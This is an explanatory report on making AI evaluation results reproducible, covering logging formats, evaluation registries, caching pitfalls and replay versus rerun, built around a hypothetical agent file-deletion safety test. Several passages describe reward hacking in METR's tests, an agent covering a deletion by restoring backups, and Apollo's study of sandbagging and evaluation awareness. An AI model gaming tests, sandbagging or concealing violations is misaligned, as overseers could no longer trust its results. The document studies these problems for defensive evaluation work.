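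Sharing also exposes labs to untrusted code, a risk that a simulation platform can manage centrally. Inspect can open a stranger's log without running any code that the log names. Retrying or rescoring the evaluation runs that code, so AISI warns users to do this only with logs they trust. A lab that wants to check a stranger's result therefore has to read the code first or run it somewhere isolated.

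Container-based formats such as Harbor do more to keep the environment the same. A Harbor task is a folder with the instructions, a recipe for building the container, limits on time and computing resources, and a test script that produces the score. A second lab can build the container from the recipe, but a build done a month later may install newer versions of some programs. The deletion test therefore requires the digest of the finished image.

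*JudgeArena* (2026) describes a framework for evaluations that use language models as judges. The framework handles default settings well. Its run record stores the value of each key setting, including defaults, because a later version of the software might change them. It also stores hashes that reveal differences between prompts, and counts missing results alongside wins, losses and ties. However, the record omits the commit if the program is run outside a Git repository. The interface for the deletion test would not start in that case, since nobody could later tell which code had produced the result.

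Strict requirements would be a mistake in a project that collects old results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner et al.) requires few fields because many published scores lack basic information. It marks unknown settings as missing instead of assuming defaults. Software checks each submission for required fields, data types and permitted values. A package for new runs can require much more, because the evaluator still has the information.

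### What official guidance asks for

NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks, may be the most detailed official document in this area. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and accepted comments until 31 March. It still seems to be a draft, since the international network's July guidance links to the January version and NIST doesn't appear to have published a final one by early December. In November, the agency issued a draft on a different subject, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and uplift is the extent to which AI improves a person's ability to do something.

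AI 800-2 covers evaluation from choosing a benchmark to reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes practices for documenting settings, tracking results, finding bugs and reporting scores for individual tasks. The draft also lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They ran each task five times in their study of 14 models and want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. In the deletion test, that would mean raising the minimum from one epoch to perhaps five.

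AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the completion of the network's guidance, which is shorter. Under this guidance, evaluators should record the model version, provider, code commit and all relevant settings, and keep full logs of both the model and the judge. They should also label each log as coming from debugging, development or the final test. Without these labels, a reader couldn't tell whether a published rate of 4 per cent came from the planned run or from the best of several tries.

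The network's guidance excludes agentic evaluations, as well as propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Strictly speaking, it therefore covers neither the agentic part of the deletion test nor the test's purpose. The guidance says that many of its practices still apply to agents, and refers readers elsewhere, including to NIST's draft, for advice on scaffolds and sandboxes.

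Some of what a reader needs won't fit into a typed field. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), includes the measurement's intent and limitations in its minimum list for evaluators. OpenAI wants each report to state whether it tests a capability, a safeguard or a difference between models, because each purpose calls for a different scaffold. An interface could offer those three as a menu. But OpenAI leaves propensity tests out of its advice because more research is needed on how the scaffold affects them, so whoever wrote the deletion test would have to explain in prose why its scaffold resembles the way people actually use the agent.

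### Errors that the checks catch

Range checks are especially useful in a safety test because many mistakes make the model look safe. Suppose someone at the second lab thinks the token budget is in thousands and enters 500 to mean 500,000. Without a range check, the agent would run out of tokens before it could delete anything, and the harness would report no violations in 500 attempts. The interface rejects the run because the minimum budget is 100,000 tokens.

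Checks on the outputs can catch similar slips. If a lab enters a violation rate of 4 per cent as 4, the value exceeds the maximum of 1. If it enters 0.96, the share of attempts *without* a violation, the value is within range, but the software can catch the error by recomputing the rate from the individual results, which show 20 violations in 500 attempts. The declaration also needs to state whether higher or lower scores are better. Batzner and colleagues point out that a score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a test of writing code.

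Units cause subtler trouble, as perplexity illustrates. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. Software adds up the model's loss *L*, which is the negative log-probability of every token in the text, divides by the text's length *N* and takes the exponential:

perplexity = exp(*L* / *N*)

Perplexity depends on the length of the text, which can be counted in tokens or words. For Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, the same total loss gives a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 8.79 / ln 5.47, is about 1.28, so the text has about 1.28 tokens per word. Both figures are correct, but if one lab published the first and another the second, a reader might well conclude that the second lab had tested a worse model or made a mistake.

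Batzner and colleagues found that perplexity scores in their own collection depended on the implementation. Checks on type, range and direction wouldn't catch a per-token score being compared with a per-word one, because both are numbers above 1 for which lower is better. The declaration also needs a unit, such as "per token", as Sim2Ls declare ångströms. If it also includes the numbers of tokens and words, the software can convert one score into the other. A precise unit solves the same problem in a safety test, where the violation rate could be 4, 5 or 12 per cent.

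### Errors that the checks miss

An evaluation can satisfy every declaration and still measure the wrong thing. For example, the sandbox for the deletion test might accidentally make the protected files read-only. When the agent tried to delete them, the operating system would stop it, and the violation rate would be zero. The second lab would download the same image, confirm its digest and get the same wrong result.

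The harness could expose this fault by running two simple scripts before it tests a real agent, one that deletes everything and one that does nothing. The first should produce a violation in all 100 scenarios and the second in none. The read-only sandbox would fail the first check.

Broken tasks also affect well-known benchmarks. Princeton University's comment reports grading errors in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the answer key was wrong, an agent that solved a task and was confident about it looked overconfident. Removing the tasks with known errors improved almost all agents' scores for predicting their own success. Checking data types would not have found the wrong answers in the key.

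Shortcuts are harder to detect because they depend on what the agent did along the way. METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours when reward hacking counted as success and about 6 hours when it didn't. An interface that checked only for a positive number of hours and the same model and settings would accept either result. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which apparent successes they disqualified and how much the result depends on that decision.

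Shortcuts made the model look more capable in METR's test, but they could make it look safer in the deletion test. For example, an agent might delete the protected folder, notice its mistake and restore the files from a backup. The hashes would match at the end, so the program would record no violation, even though the agent had disobeyed the user and might not have had a backup on a real computer.

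A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research examined whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly, when it had reason to think that high scores could lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. OpenAI reports that the model scored 100 per cent on two sets of questions and 99.6 per cent on a third task, so the scores showed little sign of sandbagging. But in the model's reasoning, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that it was aware of an alignment evaluation in 52 per cent of the samples from the sandbagging condition, compared with none of the comparison samples.

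The 52 per cent makes the good scores weaker evidence, though it doesn't show that the model would have sandbagged if it had believed the situation was real. Likewise, in the deletion test, a violation rate of 4 per cent would be more informative from an agent that rarely suspects a test than from one that suspects a test half the time. The network's guidance also cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

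### Validity checks as required outputs

The melting-point Sim2L partly deals with this kind of problem by making its "steady state" flag a required output. A safety evaluation could work the same way. The package for the deletion test would reject any result without a count of flagged shortcuts, and it could also require a count of attempts that show signs of evaluation awareness.

The case for making checks a required output is that voluntary ones are easiest to skip when the result is welcome. A developer who sees a violation rate of zero has little reason to check whether the sandbox was read-only. OpenAI already advises evaluators to review samples in every assessment for reward hacking, refusals, contamination (prior exposure to the answers), broken tasks and sandbagging. If these checks were required, a second lab would also have to do them, and the two labs could compare their findings.

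A serious objection is that many validity checks for AI agents depend on someone's interpretation of a transcript, whereas anyone with the same temperature readings and code gets the same steady-state flag. METR needed human reviewers to identify reward hacking. A language model can read far more transcripts than people can, but it makes mistakes, and a required field could make a poor judge's opinion look like a measurement.

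The 18 flagged shortcuts in the example show how misleading such a count can be. Suppose that 10 of the 500 attempts really contain a shortcut, and that the judge catches 80 per cent of real shortcuts but also flags 2 per cent of innocent attempts. It will typically flag 8 real cases and about 10 false ones, so more than half the flags are wrong. If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can estimate the true share of shortcuts as

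(*f* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*)

where *f* is the share of attempts that the judge flags, *s* is the share of real shortcuts that it catches and *b* is its false-alarm rate. With 18 flags, this gives (0.036 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 2 per cent, which is the correct 10 attempts. But if the false-alarm rate were really 3 per cent, the same 18 flags would imply only about 4 shortcuts. The evaluator would need to check the judge against a large number of human decisions to tell the difference.

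This is a reason to require more information with the count rather than leave it out. The network's guidance already asks evaluators to validate automated transcript readers against human labels on a representative sample. The interface could require the results of that comparison, the judge's version and the passages it flagged, which a person can check much faster than a whole transcript. Princeton University's comment describes a similar judge that checks each transcript against a list of rules, quotes the evidence for every violation and rates its severity. In τ-bench, the most common violations it found were wrong charges and refunds.

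The interface should also treat computed checks differently from judged ones. If the script that deletes everything fails to trigger violations, the test is broken and the software can safely block the run. A judge's flag is weaker evidence, so the package should publish the result with the flag attached, because blocking the run would let a faulty judge suppress valid results. The package should also accept "not checked" as an answer, so that a lab that can't afford human review doesn't have to enter a zero.

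When reviewers overrule a score, Inspect keeps the original value and can log who made the change and why, as AISI explains. If METR recorded its revision this way, another lab could recalculate the time horizon with and without each disputed success. Evaluation awareness would be harder to recheck because most of the evidence is in the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo access to reasoning traces since GPT-5. A lab without that access could run the same package on the same model but would have to enter "not checked" for evaluation awareness.

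## Registries and shared records of evaluations

To check another lab's result, an evaluator has to find the evaluation's code, the exact version the first lab ran, and the results of that run. nanoHUB keeps all three together, but AI evaluators usually have to look in several places.

### Finding the code and its version

The main public collection of evaluations for Inspect is Inspect Evals, which AISI created with two non-profits, Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that it held more than 70 evaluations after eight months. The collection's nine categories include Safeguards, with tests such as AgentHarm, and Cybersecurity, with tests such as Cybench. A common format also reduces the need to convert evaluations into each partner's framework, which Apollo Research had found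 painful (*Apollo Is Adopting Inspect*, 2024).

Most evaluations in the collection are volunteers' versions of published ones, so contributors have to check them against the originals. They run a frontier model on part of the dataset and investigate any score that differs from the published one by more than 5 per cent. Abbas and colleagues say such differences are fairly common because the original researchers often don't publish settings such as the temperature. To save money, contributors often test only 10 to 20 per cent of the tasks or stop at $100. With 100 tasks and a success rate near 50 per cent, a perfect copy would miss the published score by more than 5 points about one time in three, by chance alone. The check would probably detect a fault as large as the 15-point LLaMA gap, but not a small one.

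Inspect Evals is a Git repository, so a commit identifies the version that a lab used. A commit is less durable than a DOI because the repository's owner can delete the repository. The comparison with published scores applies only to the version tested, so the maintainers have to repeat their manual tests after each update.

Many safety benchmarks may not be getting updates. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 of them from 2018 to 2026 and classes the code repositories of 137 as stale, along with 96 datasets on Hugging Face. Stale code may still run, but a lab that finds a fault might have nobody to report it to.

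Hugging Face Community Evals, which started in February 2026, links evaluations to their results. A benchmark's owner adds a file in Inspect's format that describes how to run the benchmark, and the benchmark's page then collects scores from across the site. Anyone can propose a score for any model, and a badge shows whether it came from the model's author, someone else or an independent check. But the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that an entry needs only the dataset, the task and the score. An entry can also link to a fuller record elsewhere, such as in Every Eval Ever, the coalition's database. A model's author can hide results on the model's own page.

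### Inside an Every Eval Ever record

Each record in Every Eval Ever covers one run of one model. The format, which Batzner and colleagues developed with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners, has five blocks of metadata. The record for the file-deletion test might look like this:

| Block | What it holds | Entry for the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who reported the result, their relationship to the developer, and whether it came from a run or a document | Independent lab, own run |
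| Model | The model's name and how the evaluator reached it | examplelab-5-2026-11-03, through the developer's servers |
| Configuration | Settings such as temperature, token limits, tools and sandbox | High reasoning effort, 500,000 tokens |
| Results | Scores, with their range, direction and uncertainty | 0.04, lower is better, interval 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Individual results (optional) | Prompts, outputs, tool calls and the score of each attempt | 500 transcripts |

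The individual results go in a separate file. The main record can include a checksum of that file, which reveals any later change. Each attempt can also include a hash of the question and its reference answer, so software can match questions across two runs even if the labs numbered them differently.

Few evaluators would fill in all of this by hand, so the project provides converters for logs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. The converters have to do more than rename fields, because HELM spreads the details of a run over several files and Inspect's model names vary with the provider. If an Inspect log shows which snapshot answered, the converter can replace an alias such as "gpt-4o-mini" with the snapshot's name, "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18".

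When the lm-evaluation-harness converter finds no numeric score for an answer, it enters zero and marks the answer incorrect. This default looks risky for safety work. On MMLU it records a missing score as a wrong answer, but in a test where 1 means a violation and 0 means none, it would record a missing score as good behavior. The default also seems inconsistent with the project's rule of leaving unknown settings blank.

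The automatic checks warn about likely duplicates but don't reject them. A maintainer then reviews each submission before adding it to the database. After that, nobody changes the record's contents. A correction is added as a new record, and the old one links to it. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and the reason for the retraction, so anyone who published an analysis of the old records can still show which data they used.

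Under these rules, both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores are valid records, and each record lists the framework that produced the score. The maintainers don't decide which of two sound runs is right. If people dispute a record and the metadata doesn't resolve the disagreement, the maintainers can mark the record as disputed. Batzner and colleagues had not yet had to handle a dispute when they described this process.

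Every record gets a random identifier, so two labs that ran exactly the same evaluation would get different identifiers. The identifiers are useful for citing a run, but not for recognizing an equivalent run in a cache.

### How much is missing

By May 2026, the database had about 230,000 results from 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of models is somewhat inflated because "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" appear as separate entries. About 71 per cent of the results came from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, so most of the results are probably scores copied from papers, without logs of the evaluations.

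Batzner and colleagues measured how often each field was filled in. These are averages over the 31 formats, with each format counting equally:

| Field | Share filled in |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Link to the benchmark's source | 96% |
| Identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate | 30% |
| Inference platform (the service that ran the model) | 27% |
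| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum number of tokens | 23% |

If every result counts equally instead, the share of missing information is higher, because the largest sources have the most gaps. The inference platform is then unknown or absent in more than 98 per cent of rows.

That figure probably overstates the problem a little. An evaluator who runs an open model on their own computer has no platform to report and should instead fill in the field for the software that ran the model. A paper's appendix may also give a temperature that was never entered in the database. Even so, a lab that started from one of these records would usually have to guess the settings or ask the original evaluator.

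If the project had set a stricter rule and required an inference platform, though, its database would have about 2,400 results instead of 230,000. It would then be of little use for seeing which models people test or how far published scores disagree.

Because of this leniency, a reader may find a score but be unable to rerun the test, whereas every entry in nanoHUB's results database has a complete set of declared inputs. Accepting partial records also removes a reason to report more, since a lab that omits the temperature gets its score listed like everyone else's. The project could keep accepting partial records for results copied from a document, but require complete records for results submitted after a run, when the evaluator still has the log. The source block already distinguishes between these two kinds of results.

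### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) makes the gaps easier to see without changing the database's rules. It combines records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, after matching up different names for the same thing. It then traces each score to a particular part of a benchmark. For example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on "MATH" is accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500.

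Each card carries four signals:

- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes a minimal set of settings for a rerun.
- **Completeness:** how much of the benchmark's documentation exists.
- **Provenance:** who reported the score, and what risks apply to the benchmark.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same test differ by more than 5 per cent, and which settings differed.

The cards identify missing information without giving grades. A researcher sees a list of missing fields, while a policymaker sees a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

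The reproducibility signal requires only the temperature and the maximum number of tokens for an ordinary benchmark, plus some extra fields for agents. Even so, 96.5 per cent of about 50,000 results lacked at least one required field. A result that passes could still be hard to reproduce, since the signal does not cover hardware or random seeds (the starting values for random choices).

For agents, the signal also requires the evaluation framework, the plan of steps and the limits on the run. Every agentic result lacked the plan and the limits. This is a serious gap for safety tests, given how much the token budget mattered in AISI's cyber test. The converter for Inspect logs can fill in both fields, so they are probably missing because the agentic results came mostly from public leaderboards. Evaluators could close much of the gap by submitting their Inspect logs.

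The comparability signal has little data to draw on, because 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark had scores from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 groups. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold does not account for chance, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs.

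### OpenEval

A database that stores only total scores doesn't show how a model did on each question, or item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the result of every item. It presents OpenEval, a database of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Every Eval Ever can also store item-level results but doesn't require them.

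OpenEval stores the original question separately from the text the model received. In the LLaMA case, the records would have shown how the prompts differed. According to OpenEval's website, each record also has fields for the model's settings and, where a judge did the scoring, for the judge and its rubric.

Results for individual items can reveal faults that a total score hides. For example, the item-level paper examines a set of about 1,000 puzzles meant to test deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by which models got them right, they found three clusters. The correct answer was always "sheep" in one cluster, almost always "wolf" in another, and almost always "mouse" or "cat" in the third. A model's score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended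 to name, so the benchmark may not measure deduction as well as its name suggests. A second lab could reproduce the total score without noticing this problem.

One objection to publishing test questions is that they can leak into training data. The item-level paper argues that labs can delay a release or restrict access, and that developers can only filter out questions they know about.

### Coverage of safety evaluations

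Shared records cover safety much less than general capabilities. None of the 25 benchmarks with the most results in Every Eval Ever is mainly a safety test. The closest is RewardBench, which has a safety section but mainly tests models that score other models' answers. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding or the use of images. The tool that copies results from Every Eval Ever to Hugging Face handles four benchmarks, all of which test capabilities.

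OpenEval includes several safety benchmarks, such as SafetyBench, SALAD-Bench and Do-Not-Answer. These are mostly sets of questions or prompts rather than agentic tasks, such as having an agent act in a simulated network. Inspect Evals has more agentic evaluations, but it is a collection of code, and its maintainers list a trusted database of logs as something the field still needs. AISI and the EvalEval Coalition have since begun working together on the problem (Ghosh, 2026, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible*).

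Reuel and colleagues found that results that came only from the model's developer made up 0.8 per cent of results for safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 per cent for agentic benchmarks and 12.5 per cent for general ones. But these figures cover public benchmarks that outsiders can run. A developer's private test of whether a model helps with biological weapons would appear in the database only if the developer published the result, so the safety figure gives little indication of how often outsiders check the tests that matter most for a release.

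Better coverage would help labs evaluate models at lower cost and detect when a model has changed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analyzed individual results from eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. For several benchmarks, they could estimate a model's score from about ten well-chosen items, which cut the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. The same method could detect simple forms of sandbagging and reveal when a provider had changed a model without changing its name. It requires individual results from many models. A second lab could use such a test to check whether it still had the same model before paying for a full rerun.

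### Reasons to contribute

nanoHUB's database grows without anyone deciding to contribute. An AI lab, however, runs its evaluations on its own systems and then decides what to publish, so it could submit only the best of several runs.

Developers also seem to share the least, even though they know their own settings best. Reuel and colleagues could compare a developer's report with an outsider's for 180 combinations of model and benchmark. The outsiders filled in 16.6 per cent of the basic reproducibility fields on average, and the developers filled in none. The sample is small, but the pattern fits developers' incentives, since they gain from a good score whether or not anyone can reproduce it, and a full record makes faults easier to find.

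The usual argument for sharing evaluation records is that it saves everyone money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their database would cost up to about $370,000, assuming 230,000 evaluations with 1,000 short questions each, an expensive model and a judge. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, a leader of the project argues that a trustworthy shared system would spare people from running expensive evaluations repeatedly.

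The $370,000 estimate averages only $1.60 for each of the 230,000 evaluations, though, so a lab that wants one result would save little by reusing it. The cost argument for sharing is much stronger for agent evaluations, which the estimate leaves out. The database lists costs of $111 to $342 for a single agent and model on CocoaBench, a test of digital agents, and $68 to $412 on a harder test of whether agents can reproduce published research. Even then, the savings go mostly to the people who reuse a result, since the lab that shares it has already paid for the evaluation.

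The projects therefore try to make contributing easy and to reward it. A lab that has finished an evaluation already has the responses, so it only has to convert, check and upload them. Major contributors to Every Eval Ever can become co-authors of its papers, and organisations that submit through their own accounts get a check mark next to their results. These rewards probably appeal more to academics than to a company with a poor safety result.

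Independent evaluators avoid part of the problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, runs benchmarks itself and publishes the results alongside others it has collected. Some people want outside organisations to run every evaluation that a company reports with a new model, using one published method. These organisations would have the full logs and less reason to hide a bad score. But companies would have to give them access to models before release, and they would need money that didn't depend on any one company. A government or a large customer could push companies to agree by making independent results a condition of its contracts.

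Hosting evaluations on a shared platform is the closest equivalent to nanoHUB's approach. *Evaluating agents on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026) describes testing six open models on long engineering tasks with everything, from the sandboxes to the transcripts, on Hugging Face's machines. A platform like this could save a complete record of every run by default, including runs that turned out badly. It would still need the developer's permission to do the same for a closed model.

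## Caching evaluation results

Registries store results so that people can read them. A cache, such as the one that Mejia and colleagues describe for nanoHUB, also uses a stored result in place of a new run when the inputs match exactly. This is safe for a simulation that always turns the same inputs into the same output, as long as the cache key covers every input.

A language model usually picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same inputs can lead to many different outputs, and a stored output is only one of them. A lab can use it to reread or rescore what the model did on one occasion. Measuring how often an agent deletes protected files takes several separate attempts, and a cache could return the same one each time.

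### Inspect's cache

When a user turns caching on, Inspect stores each response from a model and returns it if the harness later makes an identical request. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, the key contains:

- the model's name and base URL (the address of the server)
- the message history
- the epoch number
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the tools available to the model and the setting that controls its choice among them

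Cache entries expire after one week by default. Users can change this period or turn expiry off, but the cache is still a risky place to archive results. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a bug, fixed in late October, that made some caches expire after one week even when users had set them never to expire.

The cache key includes the epoch number to keep repeated attempts separate. Suppose an agent deletes protected files on 20 per cent of its attempts at one scenario, and a lab runs ten epochs to see whether this ever happens. The chance of at least one deletion in ten separate attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Without the epoch number in the key, the last nine attempts could be cached copies of the first. The chance of seeing a deletion would then stay at 20 per cent, and the lab would report ten clean attempts four times out of five.

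The epoch doesn't separate identical requests within one pass over the tasks. The key has no scenario number, so if two scenarios in the deletion test open with the same instructions but have different files, the agent can get the same first response in both. A scaffold that asks a model the same question five times and takes a majority vote has a bigger problem, because the last four votes would be copies of the first. The scaffold's author can prevent this by adding a label, which Inspect calls a scope, to the key and giving it a different value for each vote.

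*Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general solution, a cache that stores a sequence of responses for each prompt. The programmer marks each use of the model as "repeatable" or "independent". For example, if a prompt asks for a number between 1 and 1,000 and the stored responses are 131 and 561, repeatable requests return 131 every time, while independent requests return 131, then 561, and then a new number from the model.

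Dai and colleagues tried this on a program that repairs ambiguous programming problems by generating many candidate solutions. The first run on 100 problems cost $1.10, and repeating it from the cache cost nothing. When they doubled the number of candidates from 20 to 40, the cache supplied the first 20, so the run cost $0.84 instead of $1.68. With Inspect's key, a lab that has cached five epochs and wants ten can likewise pay for only the five new ones, provided that the old entries haven't expired and the sandbox responds as it did before.

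### What counts as the same request

Other evaluation frameworks avoid copied attempts by reusing fewer responses. lmms-eval, a framework for models that handle images as well as text, reuses a response only if it classes the request as deterministic (*Response Cache*). It always sends the request to the model if the temperature is above zero or the request is for several outputs at once. lm-evaluation-harness also skips the cache when a request turns on random sampling (*LM Base Class* source code).

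This rule is safer than Inspect's for anyone who forgets about epochs, but it saves little on agent evaluations, which usually involve sampling. It also relies on the settings stated in the request. Some providers don't let users set the temperature, and a request that omits it might count as deterministic even though the model samples its answer. Even a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

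The two frameworks also leave things out of their keys. For generated answers, lmms-eval's key has the question's ID and a hash of the task's configuration, but not the full prompt. If someone corrected a question in the dataset without changing its ID or the configuration, the cache could return the answer to the old question. The hash in lm-evaluation-harness covers the type of request and its contents but not the model, so a user has to keep a separate database for each model. These omissions would cause the same silent error as the forgotten helper script in OxyMake.

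A key can also contain too much. According to a copy of the release notes on Safety CLI, an early version of Inspect's cache key included each chat message's ID, and the developers removed it to fix a caching fault. If each run creates new IDs, two requests with the same text will have different keys and the cache will never find a match.

lmms-eval refuses to store blank responses, since they often come from technical faults. In a safety test, though, a blank can be a real result, for example if a model stops without answering a dangerous question. On the next run, lmms-eval would query the model again for the blank answers and reuse all the others. If some of the new answers weren't blank, the score would shift in one direction for reasons that had nothing to do with the model.

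Every Eval Ever gives each run a random identifier instead of defining a key, because Batzner and colleagues don't assume that any fixed set of parameters identifies an evaluation. Whoever analyzes the data must therefore decide which runs count as the same, though the project plans to provide code for some common rules.

A package for safety evaluations would do better with both kinds of identifier. A hash of all the declared inputs, or *fingerprint*, would show which runs were meant to be the same evaluation, and a random run identifier would keep them apart. Ten runs that share a fingerprint but have different run identifiers are ten samples of the same evaluation. If the package used only fingerprints, software might discard nine of them as duplicates. A lab that had one of the runs would have trouble finding the other nine if the package used only run identifiers.

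### One difference at step 3 of 30

Cached agent runs are hard to reuse because each model call normally includes the conversation so far. Suppose an agent took 30 steps to free disk space, and the lab's cache holds every response except the third. In a new run, the first two steps come from the cache. At step 3 the harness queries the model, which this time lists the folders by size instead of by name. From step 4 onwards, the message history contains a different command and result, so none of the remaining 27 requests matches a stored key. This happens even if the agent then follows the same plan, because the key depends on the exact text.

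A complete cache may not prevent the problem. Inspect's cache stores the model's responses, but the agent's commands still run in the sandbox. If the harness creates the test files at the start of each attempt, a detailed file listing will show new creation times, so the next request will differ from the stored one and miss the cache. In a 30-step run, if each of the 29 tool results before the last step has a 95 per cent chance of matching the stored run exactly, the chance that the last step is still in the cache is 0.95²⁹, or about 23 per cent.

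*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) gives some evidence of how easily an agent's actions change between runs. It studied the caches inside model servers, which reuse work done on the beginning of a prompt but still generate a new answer. In several configurations, the state of these caches changed what agents did in most episodes. Different actions don't always change the score, as the paper notes, but they would prevent an evaluator from reusing cached agent responses. The paper recommends that evaluators report whether this kind of caching was on. They can't always turn it off, since UK AISI lists Anthropic as the only provider that lets Inspect users do so.

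When a run misses the cache completely, the lab pays more but gets a valid new attempt. A partial match can be worse because it joins the start of an old run to the end of a new one. If the agent decided at step 2 to delete the largest folder, every lab that starts from those stored steps would record the same decision. Five labs might report five violations though the model made the choice only once. If the model's name is an alias, the two parts of the run might also come from different versions of the model.

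Comparing prompts by meaning instead of exact text could produce more matches, and Dai and colleagues mention this as a possible extension. It seems risky for safety tests. Treating two histories as equivalent assumes that the difference between them doesn't affect what the agent does next, and whether it does is often what the evaluator is trying to find out.

### Replaying and rerunning

A *replay* reads or rescores stored model outputs without querying the model again. A *rerun* queries the model again under the same declared settings. For the deletion test, they answer different questions:

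| What a second lab wants to know | What it has to do |
|---|---|
| Do the stored attempts add up to the published rate of 4 per cent? | Replay |
| Would a different judge also find 90 refusals? | Replay, with new calls to the judge |
| Does the agent delete protected files in about 4 per cent of new attempts? | Rerun |
| Does a larger token budget change the rate? | New run with a different budget |

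Replays are useful for developing a scorer because the lab pays for the model's answers only once. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) describes an evaluation of 50,000 examples that cost $127.50. The evaluators then changed the metrics three times, rescoring the stored answers in under half a minute each time at no extra cost. Four full runs would have cost $510. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025), which tests systems that remember conversations, logs the answers so that researchers can try a stricter rubric or a different judge within minutes. Calls to a judge still cost money, but usually far less than running an agent again.

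Replaying stored outputs can also make a comparison fairer. *COMED* (2026) compares several ways of combining language models and, where possible, uses the same stored outputs for all of them, so a difference in score is less likely to come from one method getting luckier answers. The main experiments use three random seeds, each with its own part of the cache, so the comparison still includes some variation in the models' outputs.

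Auditors can use replays to check a published calculation. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) released every model response from its 600 main runs and 75 pilot runs, so anyone can regenerate its results in about an hour without an OpenAI account. This would expose an arithmetic error or a missing run, but it can't show whether the model would give similar answers today.

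A cache hit should therefore not count as a successful reproduction. Suppose a second lab copies the first lab's cache, runs the deletion test three days later and gets a violation rate of exactly 4 per cent, with every response identical. The second lab has confirmed only that it copied the files correctly and that the scoring code still works, even though the result looks like exact agreement, the strictest of the three standards. Inspect's epoch numbers don't prevent this reuse, because epoch 1 of the new run matches epoch 1 of the old one.

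*ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports two separate checks on its software, which uses language models in several scripted stages. In the first, repeating an unchanged stage with the cache on returned byte-identical output. For the second, the researchers emptied the cache and rebuilt everything several times to see how much the results varied. A package for safety evaluations could enforce the same separation by counting the cached responses in each run and labelling it a rerun only if none of the tested model's responses came from the cache.

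To replay the deletion test, a lab needs a log that includes the file hashes from before and after each attempt, because a transcript alone may not show whether the protected files changed. The log also has to show what the model actually received. Until UK AISI fixed the fault in late October 2026, the inputs and outputs in an Inspect log could change if the agent later edited a message. A lab replaying an older log from an agent that edited messages might rescore a conversation that differs from the one that took place.

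That month, Inspect's rescoring command also stopped loading scorer code from a file specified in the log, which made it safer to rescore logs from other people.

### Reconstructing an agent's decisions

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, tried to measure whether logs contain enough to reconstruct what an agent decided and why. Solozobov's program looks for twelve kinds of evidence, including the exact model version, the prompts and scaffold, the agent's permissions, the raw messages, the identity of the scorer or monitor, and any errors and retries. Each item counts as 1 if it is present, 0.5 if partial and 0 if missing, and the "sufficiency" score is the average:

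sufficiency = (present + 0.5 × partial) / 12

The program scored four logs:

| Log | Present | Partial | Missing | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding session from a public dataset | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Web research task from a public dataset | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.458 |
| Inspect log from a mock model | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0.667 |
| Synthetic log in Inspect's style | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0.833 |

None of the four met the conditions for what Solozobov calls counterfactual replay, which means running a recorded decision again with something changed, such as the agent's permissions. This is closer to a rerun than to a replay as defined above. It requires the exact model version, everything the agent had seen, the sampling settings, the permissions in force and a way to rebuild the environment. Only the synthetic log fully identified its model version.

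The study is too small to show how good safety evaluators' logs usually are. Solozobov wrote the highest-scoring log for the demonstration, and the next highest came from a mock model, a stand-in used for testing software. Nobody had prepared the two public logs as evidence for a safety decision. Solozobov chose the twelve criteria without testing them against other people's judgment. Two of the twelve don't come from the log, since the user supplies one and the program writes the other. Without those two, the coding session would score 0.35.

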